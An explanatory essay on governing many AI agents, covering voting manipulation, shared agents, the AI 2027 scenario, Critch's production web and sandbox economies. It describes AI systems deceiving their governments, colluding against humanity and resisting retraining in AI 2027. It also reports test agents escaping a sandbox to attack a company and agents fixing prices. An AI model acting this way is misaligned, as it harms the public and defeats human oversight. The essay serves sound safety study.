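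They also point out that voters have less reason to manipulate a vote when they know little about how others will vote. This helps little if some agents are much more capable than others, because the strongest agents may predict the others' votes very well. Where it fits the question, a simple rule such as the median protects weaker agents that couldn't work out a manipulation or notice one.

An agent that proposes options can also manipulate the result by adding a slightly worse version of its own option. Suppose 60 of 100 assistants prefer removal firm A to firm B, so A wins under the Borda count. Firm B's agent then adds a second, slightly more expensive offer, which everyone ranks just below its original offer. Firm A now gets 120 points, two from each of the 60 assistants that rank it first and none from the 40 that rank it last. B's original offer wins with 140 points, one from each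 of the 60 assistants that rank it second and two from each of the 40 that rank it first.

Under other rules, adding a near-duplicate of an option can make that option lose. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group in which 52 per cent prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly, the Indian restaurant wins with 48 per cent of first choices. AI agents can easily write thousands of slightly different proposals, so they need a rule whose winner doesn't depend on near-duplicates.

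### Who gets a vote

AI agents can copy their proposals and, unlike human voters, can also copy themselves. Suppose Ruth, Owen and the removal firm use agents to vote on rules for the building's lift. Their shares of the vote depend heavily on what gets counted.

| | Ruth | Owen | Removal firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents running** | 1 | 4 | 95 |
| **Monthly spending on computing** | £10 | £40 | £450 |
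| **Share with one vote per agent** | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| **Share with one vote per principal** | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| **Share with one vote per pound spent** | 2% | 8% | 90% |

With one vote per agent, Owen can win a majority by starting 100 more copies of his assistant, which would give him 104 of the 200 votes. The firm can respond by starting more copies of its own agents. If everyone does this, each principal will run as many of the cheapest agents as it can afford. Votes will then depend on spending anyway, and much of the computing will go to agents that exist only to vote.

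One vote per principal removes the reason to make copies, because Owen has one vote whether he runs four agents or a thousand. However, the building then needs a way to identify which principal each agent serves, and the firm could set up 20 shell companies that each claim a vote. Social choice theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by using several identities. One vote per principal has this property only if somebody checks identities. It also gives a firm, a family and a country of a billion people the same say, unless the rule counts the people behind each of them.

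One vote per unit of resources withstands both tricks, since dividing £450 among 20 companies still gives 450 votes. But it gives the most power to whoever already has the most resources. If votes followed capability in the model of self-accelerating growth, a leader with a capability of 10 would have 41 per cent of the votes against three laggards with 4.7 each. When the leader reaches 100 and the laggards 8.3, its share is 80 per cent, and the laggards' votes no longer matter. A rule that gives the leader only a quarter of the votes could also fail, because the leader's disagreement point improves as it pulls ahead, and it may do better by walking away.

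When agents vote on preferences, counting principals, or the people behind them, is the easiest method to justify. If several copies of an agent all serve Ruth, the extra copies have no additional interests to represent. But this reasoning doesn't apply to questions of fact. If Ruth and Owen use the same model to judge an insurance certificate, their two votes provide little more information than one, even though they are separate principals. If Ruth uses two very different models, both may deserve a vote. Conitzer and colleagues likewise suggest that equal votes may be wrong for human feedback on AI when some raters are more experienced or when some influence others.

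Copying also undermines the limit on delegated votes. If no delegate may hold more than five votes, a popular agent can make 20 copies of itself, which together can hold 100. The copies will share most of their errors, so the group again depends on a single judgment. The limit would have to apply to the combined votes of a model and closely related models, however many accounts they use, to work among AI agents.

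### From voting to a shared agent

Several principals can also share one agent instead of sending separate agents to vote. Developers already face a version of this when they train a model on ratings from people who disagree. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to get high predicted ratings. When people disagree, this method combines their preferences by a rule the developer may not have chosen deliberately. Conitzer and colleagues point out that some standard versions implicitly use the Borda count, whose result can change when near-duplicate options are added.

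One proposal is to make the rule for combining preferences explicit. For example, a jury could rank each set of answers, and a chosen voting method could combine the jurors' rankings into a single ranking for training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the work that followed, including proofs that some training methods violate desirable conditions for combining preferences.

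Conitzer and colleagues also consider giving different groups their own AI systems, just as friends who disagree about dinner can go to different restaurants. Unlike the diners, these systems may have to interact and may come into conflict, so Conitzer and colleagues suggest finding out whether it is possible to avoid having several AI systems with competing goals.

The classic recipe for a shared agent comes from the economist John Harsanyi. If the principals have the same beliefs, an agent is Pareto-optimal for them when it maximises a weighted sum of their payoffs,

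*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂,

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the payoffs and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. Take the two lift timetables from earlier, one worth 10 to Ruth and 2 to Owen, and the other worth 4 to Ruth and 5 to Owen. A shared agent chooses the first if Ruth's weight is more than one third and the second if it is less. Both choices are Pareto-optimal, so the theorem can't settle which weights are right. The principals have to agree on them, and also on a common scale for their payoffs.

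### When the principals disagree about the facts

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, found that fixed weights are no longer the best the principals can do when their beliefs differ. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

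A robot with equal, fixed weights always cuts the cake in half, so Alice and Bob each get 20. Both would prefer a bet in which Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Each sees a 90 per cent chance of winning, so each values the bet at 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27.

Their general result is that a Pareto-optimal agent has to do two things. When it estimates how good an action is for Alice, it uses Alice's beliefs, and it uses Bob's beliefs for Bob. As evidence comes in, it also shifts weight towards the principal whose beliefs predicted that evidence better. If principal *i* has weight *w*ᵢ and gave probability *p*ᵢ to what actually happened, the new weight is

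*w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂).

Suppose Ruth and Owen start with weights of 0.5 each, and Ruth gives an event a probability of 0.9 while Owen gives it 0.3. If the event happens, Ruth's new weight is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and Owen's is 0.25. If it doesn't, Ruth's weight falls to 0.125 and Owen's rises to 0.875. If five independent events with these same forecasts all happen, Owen's weight falls to about 0.004, and the agent would almost ignore him.

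The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. A lower weight for Owen means that he lost a bet that looked good to him when he made it, not that his interests have become less important. When the principals have the same beliefs, they always give the same probability to what happens, so the weights never change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's.

It isn't obvious that principals should want such an agent. In the cake example, the bet always produces a total payoff of 30, while cutting the cake produces 40. If Alice's and Bob's payoffs are comparable, the bet leaves them worse off in total. They both like it only because they disagree about the cake, and at least one of them must be badly mistaken.

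Critch and Russell rule out some of these mistakes by assuming that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This assumption matters when one principal has a much better AI system. If Owen knew that Ruth's forecasts came from a stronger model, he should move his own forecasts towards hers, and the weights would then shift much less. If he didn't know, their shared agent could gradually give more weight to Ruth's interests, turning her early lead in AI into lasting control over the agent.

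The loser also has to accept the result. Owen might try to switch off an agent that had nearly stopped serving him, and Critch and Russell's model leaves out what the principals do once the agent is running. Critch and Russell mention such acceptance as a condition for contracts of this kind but leave the principals' continuing control to future work. Their broader aim was to make a shared system attractive enough that two nations would build one together instead of racing to build their own.

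### The joint successor in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a fictional scenario of a fast takeoff in which the United States and China eventually build a shared system called Consensus-1. The system appears in both of the scenario's endings but serves different parties in each.

In the ending where the race continues, both countries' leading AI systems secretly have their own goals. In 2029, they propose ending a dangerous arms build-up by replacing themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, that would want both countries to flourish. The governments agree, but Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between the two AI systems' goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

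In the other ending, the leading American company, OpenBrain, slows down to make its AI safer. Its system, Safer-4, is loyal to the Americans who control it, but the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is not loyal to China. DeepCent-2 secretly admits this to Safer-4 and offers a deal. Because the American side is stronger, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 replace China's government with an American puppet state, in return for a few per cent more of those resources. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells China only about a decoy treaty and not about the real one, which Consensus-1 enforces.

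The plan addresses the commitment problem between a rising power and a declining one by making the treaty harder to break. The two AI systems design Consensus-1 together and give it one overriding task, enforcing the treaty. They also design chips that can run nothing else, and both countries gradually replace their old chips under international monitoring. If one side broke the deal when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already enforced the treaty, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure.

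The plan is weakest when the two designers differ in ability. *AI 2027* says that nobody can build such a successor today, but predicts that it will be easy once people know how to align a superintelligence. Each side could then build a system that follows the treaty, but each must also check that the other hasn't hidden a secret loyalty in the shared design. In the ending where the race continues, the Chinese developer is about three months behind in late 2027, which is a long time when AI improves that fast. The weaker system would have to find a flaw that a stronger one had hidden, and the oversight games described earlier suggest that it would often fail. So it might prefer a simpler design that it fully understands, even if that design divided the resources less efficiently.

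In the ending in which everyone dies, Consensus-1 maximises something like Harsanyi's sum, *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂, where both payoffs belong to AI systems. No human has a weight, so people matter only if one of those systems cares about them. The agreement between the two systems, which is collusion in the sense used earlier, could be Pareto-optimal for them and still be a disaster for everyone else.

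Even a small weight for humanity might have changed this. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 1, the Earth accounts for a thousandth of the two AI systems' payoffs, and humans' payoff depends entirely on survival. A combined human weight of just over 0.001 would then be enough for Consensus-1 to leave the Earth alone. But someone with bargaining power would have to insist on that weight. In both endings, China's people have a very powerful agent at the negotiations, but it gets them nothing because it is negotiating for itself.

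Loyal agents also leave people out. In the slower ending, Safer-4 answers to an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials. The members discuss whether its instructions should balance the interests of all humans, the interests of Americans, or their own views, weighted equally, but they mostly avoid answering. Russia, Europe, Africa and South America have no system able to bargain at this level, so giving a vote to each principal in the negotiations wouldn't help them, and what they receive depends on the generosity of the principals who take part.

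Conitzer and colleagues suggest starting from everyone a system will affect, and choosing representatives where asking them all is impractical. They mention citizens' assemblies, elected representatives and delegated votes, as well as people who speak for small children and animals. These methods would give designers a list of the interests that a joint agent should include, though they would not force two superpowers to act on it.

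The signatories can also lose their say. Consensus-1 puts the treaty ahead of later orders and attempts to retrain it, so neither government could change the terms if its citizens regretted them. Ordinary treaties let countries withdraw or renegotiate, which makes them less reliable but lets a later generation correct a mistake. A joint agent could allow changes that both countries approve under agreed procedures, though in *AI 2027* the two AI systems would have had good reason to leave that option out.

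## Whether aligning each agent with its principal is enough

In both endings of *AI 2027*, at least one powerful AI system betrays the people it works for. Suppose instead that every person, firm and government had an agent that faithfully pursued what its principal wanted. Could people still lose control of the world, or even die out?

Agents that are each aligned with their principals can still cause losses short of extinction. Ruth's and Owen's faithful assistants both padded their bookings, and Sourbut and colleagues proved that perfect control of each agent doesn't ensure good outcomes for the principals. But everyone involved would want to avoid extinction, and very capable agents should see it coming. In 2021, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether that shared motive and foresight would be enough to prevent it.

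### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how humanity could die out without any single person or machine being responsible. In the main story, competing software companies sell AI assistants that can do a manager's job. Firms that use them decide faster and take business from those that don't. The automated firms trade more and more with one another until together they can make everything they need. Critch calls this network the production web. One firm then builds an AI engineer, which improves the management software. Within a few years, most firms in the web have replaced all their human workers.

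For a while people are well off, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with few records to check. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely placating them. The courts don't help, because the main test in competition law is whether consumers benefit, and consumers are benefiting. By the time everyone agrees that something is badly wrong, the factories are well defended and people can't live without them. The firms eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water, farmland and oxygen.

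Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate themselves and keep up. In the banking version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. In a faster version, which passes the point of no return in its second year, three rival organisations avoid a war by agreeing to divide the Earth among themselves, so people lose even though the agents cooperate well.

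Critch calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, because it continues after a disturbance and doesn't depend on who carries out which step. A group walking to a restaurant still gets there if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. In the production web, competition keeps the process going by rewarding whichever firm automates next.

The argument has five premises:

1. Firms that give AI more freedom produce more, and they grow at the expense of firms that don't.
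2. Human checks take time, so each board cuts them back, although it would prefer every board to keep them.
3. Boards and governments fail to agree on a limit while they could still enforce one.
4. The concessions add up until people can't take back control.
5. An economy that competition steers towards production, with nobody in control of it, eventually destroys what people need to live.

Critch explained the second premise in his replies to critics, using the example of an automated chief executive. At first it meets its board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to skip more and more of them. It warns the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead, so it has followed their instructions throughout.

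### Christiano's reply

Christiano thought that the machines in this story were plainly misaligned. A loyal firm would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. Competition explains why firms produce so much, but not why their owners stop benefiting.

Loyal agents would also have several chances to prevent the disaster. An AI chief executive could tell its board where things were heading and ask for help avoiding an outcome terrible for both of them. If water or oxygen ran short, agents that can build factories could put the same effort into securing supplies. Christiano considers it a standard example of misalignment when an agent keeps its principal happy from day to day while drifting away from what the principal really wants.

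In the discussion of Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Christiano had already described how people with aligned agents might manage their shared affairs. Firms and governments could use aligned AI much as individuals do, and agents that represent individuals could take part in markets and democracies. AI could also help negotiate and draft agreements. Another commenter on the 2021 post added that even if the first loyal agents were bad at cooperating, people could ask them to design better ones.

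One commenter applied this argument to states. If AI advisers don't lie to the leaders of the major powers, those leaders will learn that they are about to die along with everyone else. Only a handful of governments would have to agree on a limit. These governments already regulate companies for much less serious reasons, and they could give up a lot and still be ahead of smaller rivals. The one exception the commenter allowed was that AI might let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

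If a catastrophe happened anyway, Christiano would therefore look for another cause. The agents might not really have been loyal, or people might have lost their bargaining power because someone seized their property or defeated them in a war. He thought treaties to prevent those outcomes deserved more attention than the order in which firms automate jobs.

### What human control costs

Christiano also argued that competition alone would take far too long to eliminate human values. In his example, most of the world reinvests 99 per cent of its income, while one group reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human welfare. He estimated that this group's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the share falls by only 31 per cent. Either way, the group ends up thousands of times richer and can easily afford to look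 after people.

The same calculation applies to human checks. If checks reduce a firm's growth rate by a fraction *c*, by the time its rivals have grown *G*-fold, its size relative to theirs has fallen by a factor of *G* to the power *c*.

| Human checks slow growth by | Relative size after rivals grow 100-fold | Relative size after rivals grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 95% | 91% |
| **4%** | 83% | 69% |
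| **20%** | 40% | 16% |
| **50%** | 10% | 1% |

Critch agreed that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run, but he expected firms that ignored human values to have a larger advantage early in a multipolar takeoff. If approval takes a day and a rival's agents decide in a minute, a slowdown of 20 or 50 per cent is easy to imagine. This delay puts a firm behind only if its rivals skip approval, which is why Critch wants an agreement that everyone will accept the same delay.

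Critch also worried that people who care about human welfare would try to gain influence by copying or investing in firms that pursue only growth, which would strengthen those firms. Christiano asked what gave such firms their advantage. He asked for an example of how American and Chinese manufacturers could cooperate better than their countries, since a firm that shared its methods freely with foreign rivals would lose money. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. That isn't convincing, because firms that served people could make the same deal.

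### The premise in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and points out that tiny imperfections add up over a million decisions. Christiano accepts that there are degrees, but thinks the production web is dangerous only to the extent that its agents are misaligned. If an aligned agent is by definition one that won't help to bring about a disaster its principal would regret, then a production web of aligned agents could hardly lead to one. But Christiano doubted that commercial incentives would be enough to get people to build and buy such agents, since many customers would be content with an agent that passed its audits and kept the board happy.

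It also matters whom an agent serves. Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live. An agent perfectly loyal to the share price would then harm the shareholders.

The main dispute is about the third premise, whether faithful agents and their principals would agree on a limit in time. One commenter thought the answer depended on how hard it is to check an agent. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the agent is only slightly misaligned, and the problem is that competition makes boards skip such a quick check, which better rules and institutions could fix. But if checking an agent takes a large share of the effort used to train it, alignment itself is the obstacle, as Christiano believes.

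The experiments so far offer some support to each side. Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce when their instructions conflicted, and its agents that sold the same product kept prices high without communicating. Agreeing to slow down requires similar skills, so capable agents may well be able to do it. But a price agreement pays every seller from the start, while a slowdown costs money now to prevent a disaster that nobody has yet seen. Competition law may also hinder such an agreement, since it limits what rival companies can agree on.

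Christiano claims that aligned agents would warn their principals. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but none alerted a human. These agents weren't well aligned, so the incident doesn't refute his claim, but it shows that a leading developer's agents didn't yet behave as his argument requires.

Researchers could test this directly by having people run competing firms through AI agents in a simulated economy where production slowly damages something they all share. They could vary how capable the agents were, how long human checks took, and whether agents could propose agreements. If capable, faithful agents warned their principals and helped them limit the damage, that would support Christiano. If the principals heard the warnings but carried on because their rivals did, that would support Critch, and more loyal agents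 wouldn't help much.

In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that a race between two or more societies will cause human extinction this century. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 per cent at most. These are personal guesses, but they explain why he wanted more researchers to work on bargaining and shared control.

In the discussion of his 2020 survey, Critch also argued that giving everybody a more powerful agent could make society less stable, because people would fight over what the agents were doing and whether it was fair. He wanted developers to build agents whose conduct outsiders could understand and recognise as fair, rather than hope that loyal agents would make themselves that way later.

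### Gradual disempowerment

Christiano's reply is mainly about people who own part of the automated economy. Someone who owns nothing could have a perfectly loyal agent that has very little to bargain with.

Suppose a firm and its workers make £100 of profit together and nothing apart. Nash's bargaining solution gives each side £50. If AI lets the firm make £80 without the workers, only £20 depends on an agreement, so the firm gets £90 and the workers get £10. If AI can replace the workers completely, they get nothing. A better negotiator can't change this, because a strike no longer costs the firm anything.

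Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could gradually lose influence over society's main systems, ending in an existential catastrophe. This wouldn't require a sudden jump in ability or openly hostile AI. One way it could happen is through a loss of bargaining power. Governments have practical reasons to listen to people when they depend on workers for taxes and on soldiers who could refuse to fire. Those reasons weaken if machines do the work and the fighting.

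*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic version in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they eventually can't afford what they need to survive. No single agent causes this, so much of the remedy has to come after developers have built the systems, through how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their income.

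The process might not run to its end. People without wages would still have votes, at least at first, and Christiano noted that taxes already move a lot of money from people who save to people who don't. A tax of a few per cent on an economy that had grown a hundredfold could support everyone well. But people might lose the power to collect it, especially if firms could move to countries with lower taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a long technical slowdown or a sudden takeover could interrupt the process.

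Kulveit and colleagues think that prevention would take more research and data, international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes to society. That is much harder than fixing one model. A useful early sign would be a government or company that stopped responding to people as it needed them less, even while those people grew richer.

### Dangers in different worlds

The production web can arise only among rivals, so a world with one dominant power would avoid it. That world has other dangers, as this rough comparison shows.

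| | Unipolar | Multipolar with similar systems | Multipolar with different systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One shared flaw** | Can affect everything, with no outside power to step in | Can affect every power at once | Probably affects some powers and not others |
| **Concentrated power** | Severe, because everyone depends on one party | Lower, unless the developer can control its customers' copies | Lower, until one power pulls far ahead |
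| **Conflict** | Low once nobody can resist, but high before that | Possible, because similar agents can serve rival principals | Possible, and more likely if the balance of power shifts quickly |
| **Pressure to cut safety** | Low once nobody can catch up | High, though rivals may share safety methods | High, and whoever skips safety work may gain a lead |

Gradual disempowerment is possible in all three worlds. A single ruler with an AI workforce would need other people even less than competing rulers would.

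Whether variety makes the world safer depends on how many systems must fail before the damage is irreversible. Suppose three powers each have an AI system with a 10 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If the systems are copies, either all three have the flaw or none does, but if they are completely different, whether one is flawed has no bearing on whether the others are.

| The catastrophe happens if | Chance with identical systems | Chance with independent systems |
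|---|---|---|
| **All three systems are flawed** | 10% | 0.1% |
| **At least two are flawed** | 10% | 2.8% |
| **At least one is flawed** | 10% | 27.1% |

Variety among agents helps a great deal when sound systems can contain a flawed one, and it makes faults easier to notice. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* explains that when every agent has the same weakness, their failure can look like agreement. Several agents check the work and all confidently approve it, so the person in charge sees nothing unusual. An agent with a different weakness might have objected.

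But variety does harm when one flawed system is enough to cause a catastrophe. In one of Critch's shorter stories, two countries set their AI systems to retaliate with full force if the systems detect an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Human operators wouldn't prevent this if their orders were to retaliate whenever the system reported an attack. More kinds of system create more ways for such a war to start, and they give inspectors more designs to examine. When many users share a model, a developer that finds a flaw in it can sometimes correct it everywhere with one update.

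Competition makes poorly aligned agents a bigger problem. A commenter who sided with Christiano in the 2021 discussion noted that aligned systems may have to compete with unaligned ones already in use, so making them safe can't make them much less capable. The commenter suspected that aligned systems would need a substantial head start.

Unequal progress can cancel the benefit of variety. If the leader's system can override the other two, only the leader's flaw matters, and the risk is 10 per cent whether the laggards' systems are similar or not. Variety protects people best when several different systems are strong enough to restrain one another. In a fast takeoff, that may not last long.

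### Proposals for whole networks of agents

Critch recommends both giving agents strong preferences against harming humanity and reducing the competitive pressure on them. Reducing that pressure requires someone to set rules for agents that belong to different principals.

One set of proposals concerns markets. Tomašev and colleagues' *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies economies of AI agents by whether somebody designed them and by their permeability, meaning how freely events inside them can affect the economy outside. The default is a fully open economy that nobody designed. The alternative is a sandbox, a separate market with controlled boundaries. Riskier sectors might require agents to prove themselves in a sealed sandbox first.

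Suppose a regulator applied this to agents that trade electricity. It would need a realistic simulated market, a standard for passing, and a way to keep untested agents out of the real market. It might let agents that pass trade with small budgets at first, then raise the limits. The grid operator could enforce the rule by refusing orders from agents without a certificate. The rule would also address part of Critch's worry, because every firm would have to wait and none would gain by skipping the test. But firms could still move their business to a country without the rule, and a test of today's agents is weak evidence of how the market will behave after half of them get new models.

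Companies have tried small sandboxes. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market, so its agents' deals affect nobody outside. Anthropic's Project Deal exchanged real goods, but only among its own employees and on small budgets. Neither had to keep out agents trying to break the rules. OpenAI's cybersecurity test did have to contain its agents, but they found a way to communicate and then attacked an outside company. A sandbox therefore needs security that holds against the agents inside it, which will be harder to achieve as agents get stronger.

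*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason to supervise the market as well as its members. Under its patchwork AGI hypothesis, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, might first appear in a group of narrower agents with complementary skills. For example, one agent might find weaknesses in software, another might write programs to exploit them, and a third might rent computers and recruit the other two. Each could pass a safety test that covered only what it could do alone.

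One proposal is sandbox economies with carefully designed market rules, records that auditors can examine, reputation systems and human oversight. The operator of such an economy would need to know which principal stands behind each agent, keep records that agents can't alter, and have the power to suspend a whole group of agents. A company can do all this for its own agents. Across companies, the job might fall to whoever runs the marketplace or the payment system, but a business that earns a fee on every transaction has a reason not to stop transactions. An independent regulator would have less of a conflict of interest but would probably know less about the technology.

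Some of the pieces existed by the end of 2026. Ibrahim and Li had built a system that tracks permissions along a delegation chain, and Shen and colleagues had tested whether groups behave worse than single agents. Auditing was less advanced. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had little time and relied on a model whose copies had taken part in it. The main protocols still lacked reputation when Tomašev's team reviewed them in February.

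Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) is broader and works best as a checklist. It divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists seven risk factors. The production web combines two of them, selection pressures and network effects, because competition selects the most automated firms and each new one makes the web more useful to the rest. The accidental war between two countries is an example of two others, destabilising dynamics and problems of commitment and trust. The paper's case studies cover failures to coordinate in driving, falsehoods that spread through networks of AI systems, and unprompted attacks on agents that oversee others.

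A checklist is easy to adopt, and developers could start by testing groups of agents for all three kinds of failure before release. Anthropic's experiments with rival copies, price fixing and unreliable reports already cover examples of each. But those agents were all Claude, and testing how Claude behaves with other developers' agents requires access to those developers' models. Developers could share access voluntarily, or a government institute could run the tests. Somebody would also need the authority to delay a release, because test results alone don't stop one.

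Research can make such demands harder to refuse. Critch argues that companies find it easy to dismiss a requirement when the necessary methods are ten years away, and harder when they are one year away or already exist. He doesn't think researchers should exaggerate what their methods can do. A working method for auditing even a small market of agents from several developers would give regulators something specific to demand.

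Enforcement between countries is the hardest part, because each country gains business by being slightly less strict than its neighbours. An agreement on minimum standards would need inspections and some penalty for states that shelter unsafe agents. Within each country, competition authorities would also have to let rival developers agree to delay a dangerous system while forbidding them to agree on prices. This distinction would be hard to apply in practice, because a delay can also keep prices high, and the firms asking for permission would know more about the danger than the officials who had to grant it.
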